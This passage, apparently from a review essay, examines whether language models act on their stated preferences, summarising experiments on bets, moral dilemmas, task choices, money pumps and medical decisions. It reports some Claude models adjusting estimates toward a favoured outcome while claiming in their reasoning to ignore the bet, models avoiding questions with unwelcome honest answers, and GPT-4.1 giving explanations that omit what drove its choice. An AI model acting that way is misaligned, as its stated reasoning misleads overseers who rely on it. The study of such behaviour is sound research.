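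I find this explanation more likely than disbelief. It is consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that the preferences did not act as incentives, but it leaves open whether they would guide a model that controlled the outcome directly. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found a similar pattern earlier in 2026, in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

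### When the answer decides the outcome

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models direct control over a promised outcome. A user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet. The bet would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without a bet, so a model unaffected by the bet should land on the good side half the time.

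Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side of the bet about 90 per cent of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent. Some Claude models revised their estimates repeatedly until the estimates reached the good side, while writing in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet.

These models were given no more evidence that the bet was real than Zhou and Ackerman's models were given that the sponsor was real, so a promise can affect what a model does even when the model can't verify it. But Betley and colleagues inferred the preference for good causes from the estimates themselves, which is weaker evidence than predicting the estimates from a ranking measured beforehand. The bias also did not depend on charity, since it was among the strongest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked.

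An exploratory experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether stated preferences guide behavior. Betley and colleagues told models to send bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always failed, and counted how often each model tried. In separate questions, the models rated how much they would like a donation to each recipient. The correlation between ratings and attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

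This is the best evidence here that stated preferences can predict effort, though the relationship is moderate. Betley and colleagues removed outright refusals, but wariness of controversial recipients could still lower both the ratings and the number of attempts. Differences between the models may also explain the contrast with the writing tasks, since Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test the latest ones. Running both experiments on the same models, with outcomes from the same fitted ranking, would show whether the task or the model explains the contrast.

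### General principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares what a model says it values in general with what it chooses in particular cases. The researchers wrote 23 general questions about moral dilemmas, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other matters, each asking the model to choose between two principles. They paraphrased each question ten times to estimate how often the model favoured each principle. They then put the model in concrete situations where each option fitted one of the two principles, changing one detail at a time.

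The main measure is the absolute difference between how often a model endorses a principle in its general answers and how often it follows that principle in the cases. If those rates are 90 and 50 per cent, the deviation is 0.4.

| Subject | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.241 | 0.423 |
| Risk | 0.466 | 0.260 |
| Fairness | 0.203 | 0.248 |
| Reciprocity | 0.617 | 0.288 |
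| Other | 0.321 | 0.632 |
| All questions | 0.371 | 0.355 |

They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose sides in the concrete cases but gave neutral replies to 84 per cent of the general questions on average, so they left it out of the comparison.

Chance accounts for part of these figures. An agent that gave ten general answers and ten concrete ones at random would show an average deviation of about 0.18. Gu and colleagues also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the general answers predict the concrete ones. It averaged 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This difference doesn't support their conclusion that context changed GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply, because the divergence is calculated from the same rates of choice as the deviation. If the rate of choosing an option falls from 90 per cent in the general answers to 50 per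 cent in the concrete ones, the divergence is 0.51. A fall from 60 to 20 per cent gives 0.33, although the deviation is 0.4 in both cases. The divergence is larger in the first case because the general answers were nearly unanimous.

Some of the deviations are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, and steered an imaginary car into one person to spare five pedestrians, but would not steer it into two. Someone can consistently accept one death to save five people but refuse to accept two. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. The concrete version cast the model as Peter or Kate and asked whom it liked. The answer to the general question is a belief about people, not a preference, so the model's answer about whom it liked can't contradict it.

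The same example does show that GPT-4.1's stated reasons were a poor guide to its choices. As Peter, it chose the more attractive partner, but as Kate, with the same looks and income, it chose the higher earner. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and did not mention gender, although gender was what had changed.

*Alignment Revisited* calls the concrete choices revealed preferences, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses the same term for a wider shift from survey questions to choices in detailed scenarios. But both kinds of question are hypothetical, so the model states a choice without acting on it. The form of the question still affects which preferences are measured. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared standard one-off questions with strategic games. The preferences fitted to answers to the questions gave more weight to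 the partner's payoff and to the environment than those fitted to moves in the games.

### Choices that a model has to carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the scenarios in *Alignment Revisited* were hypothetical. In their own experiments, 20 models had to start work on whichever option they selected. The models chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work.

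Among tasks that required the same amount of output, models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not welcome. Nearly all of them preferred questions designed to elicit what models write when free to write anything. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question typically implied that it would choose the favourite over the other 97 per cent of the time.

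Cycles among the questions became rarer as capability rose (a correlation of −0.67). Models with a strong bias towards the first or second position account for some of this, and excluding them weakened the correlation to −0.60. For professional work, excluding them weakened it to −0.25, which was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues reply that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. This is true of the choices, but a position bias is not evidence of how a model values the tasks.

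These choices are more like an animal's because the model has to do the task it picks. If it picks the longer list, for example, it has to sort that list. But it gives up nothing else, so picking one question over another shows only which it favours. A forager that walks further for berries also shows how much it values them.

### Trading round a cycle

A more demanding test would run a money pump on a language model, using a cycle in its own preferences. No published experiment appears to do this, though related work exists.

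*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) comes closest to testing whether a model acts on its stated preferences. Its method gives a model a problem involving several resources, asks which resource in each pair it would rather have, and counts the cycles in its answers. It then asks whether the model wants to change its preferences to remove a particular cycle. This measures whether a model endorses consistency, as people often do when they see their own cycles, but the model never trades and so cannot lose anything. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024), model agents did trade. Prices did not settle where supply met demand, and the agents did not adjust to the results of earlier rounds. The study measured prices and did not try to exploit cycles in any agent's preferences.

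If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, an experimenter could give it A and some credits, each of which excuses it from a tedious sorting task. The experimenter could then offer to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, charging one credit per swap. A model that tends to agree with whatever a user suggests would also lose credits this way, so the experimenter should make the offers in the opposite order too. A model with cyclic preferences should refuse the reversed offers, while an agreeable one would accept both sets. The experimenter should show the model its earlier trades in only some runs, since access to the record may let it detect that it is back at A.

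Economists can also estimate losses from purchase records, without staging any trades. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) describes a set of purchases as containing a money pump if exchanging the bundles between the dates of purchase would have lowered the total cost. The model in the earlier example spent $10 on four apples and two oranges, and another $10 on two apples and four oranges when the prices were reversed. If it had bought each bundle on the other date, it would have paid $16 in total instead of $20, so the pump is worth $4. This standard is strict, because purchases contain no pump only if they fit a utility function that gives every dollar kept the same value. Applied to a model that buys supplies for a business, the method would measure the cost of inconsistency in ordinary work.

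### What would count as maximising in action

The basic requirement is that utilities fitted to a model's answers predict what it does in a different kind of task, before the experimenter has seen the result. The bitcoin transfers partly meet this requirement, but the writing competition fails it.

Stronger evidence would come from what a model gives up to get what it prefers. Suppose that its answers place question X twice as far above Y as Y is above Z. If sorting each word takes the same effort, the model should be willing to sort about twice as many words to exchange Y for X as to exchange Z for Y. A model that merely leans towards X might pick it when no work is required and abandon it as soon as some is. The model should also change its methods when the usual one fails. It could retry a broken tool out of habit, but if it found another permitted way to pay a preferred recipient and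 didn't do the same for others, that would be harder to explain without a goal.

An experimenter must also allow for the model's beliefs, since the same act can serve different goals depending on what the model believes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this for medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They then estimated the penalties for a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

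For instance, if a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm and the model cannot defer, it should diagnose the disease whenever it puts the probability above 20 per cent. If a model diagnosed the disease at 10 per cent and ruled it out at 40 per cent, no single ratio of harms could explain both decisions unless at least one was an error.

Yamin and colleagues tested versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four such problems and found substantial but imperfect consistency. All the models had trouble describing the costs that explained their decisions and adopting different costs when told to. Costs inferred from the models' decisions described their behaviour substantially better than the costs they stated. The cases were records and simulations, so the answers did not affect any patient's care.
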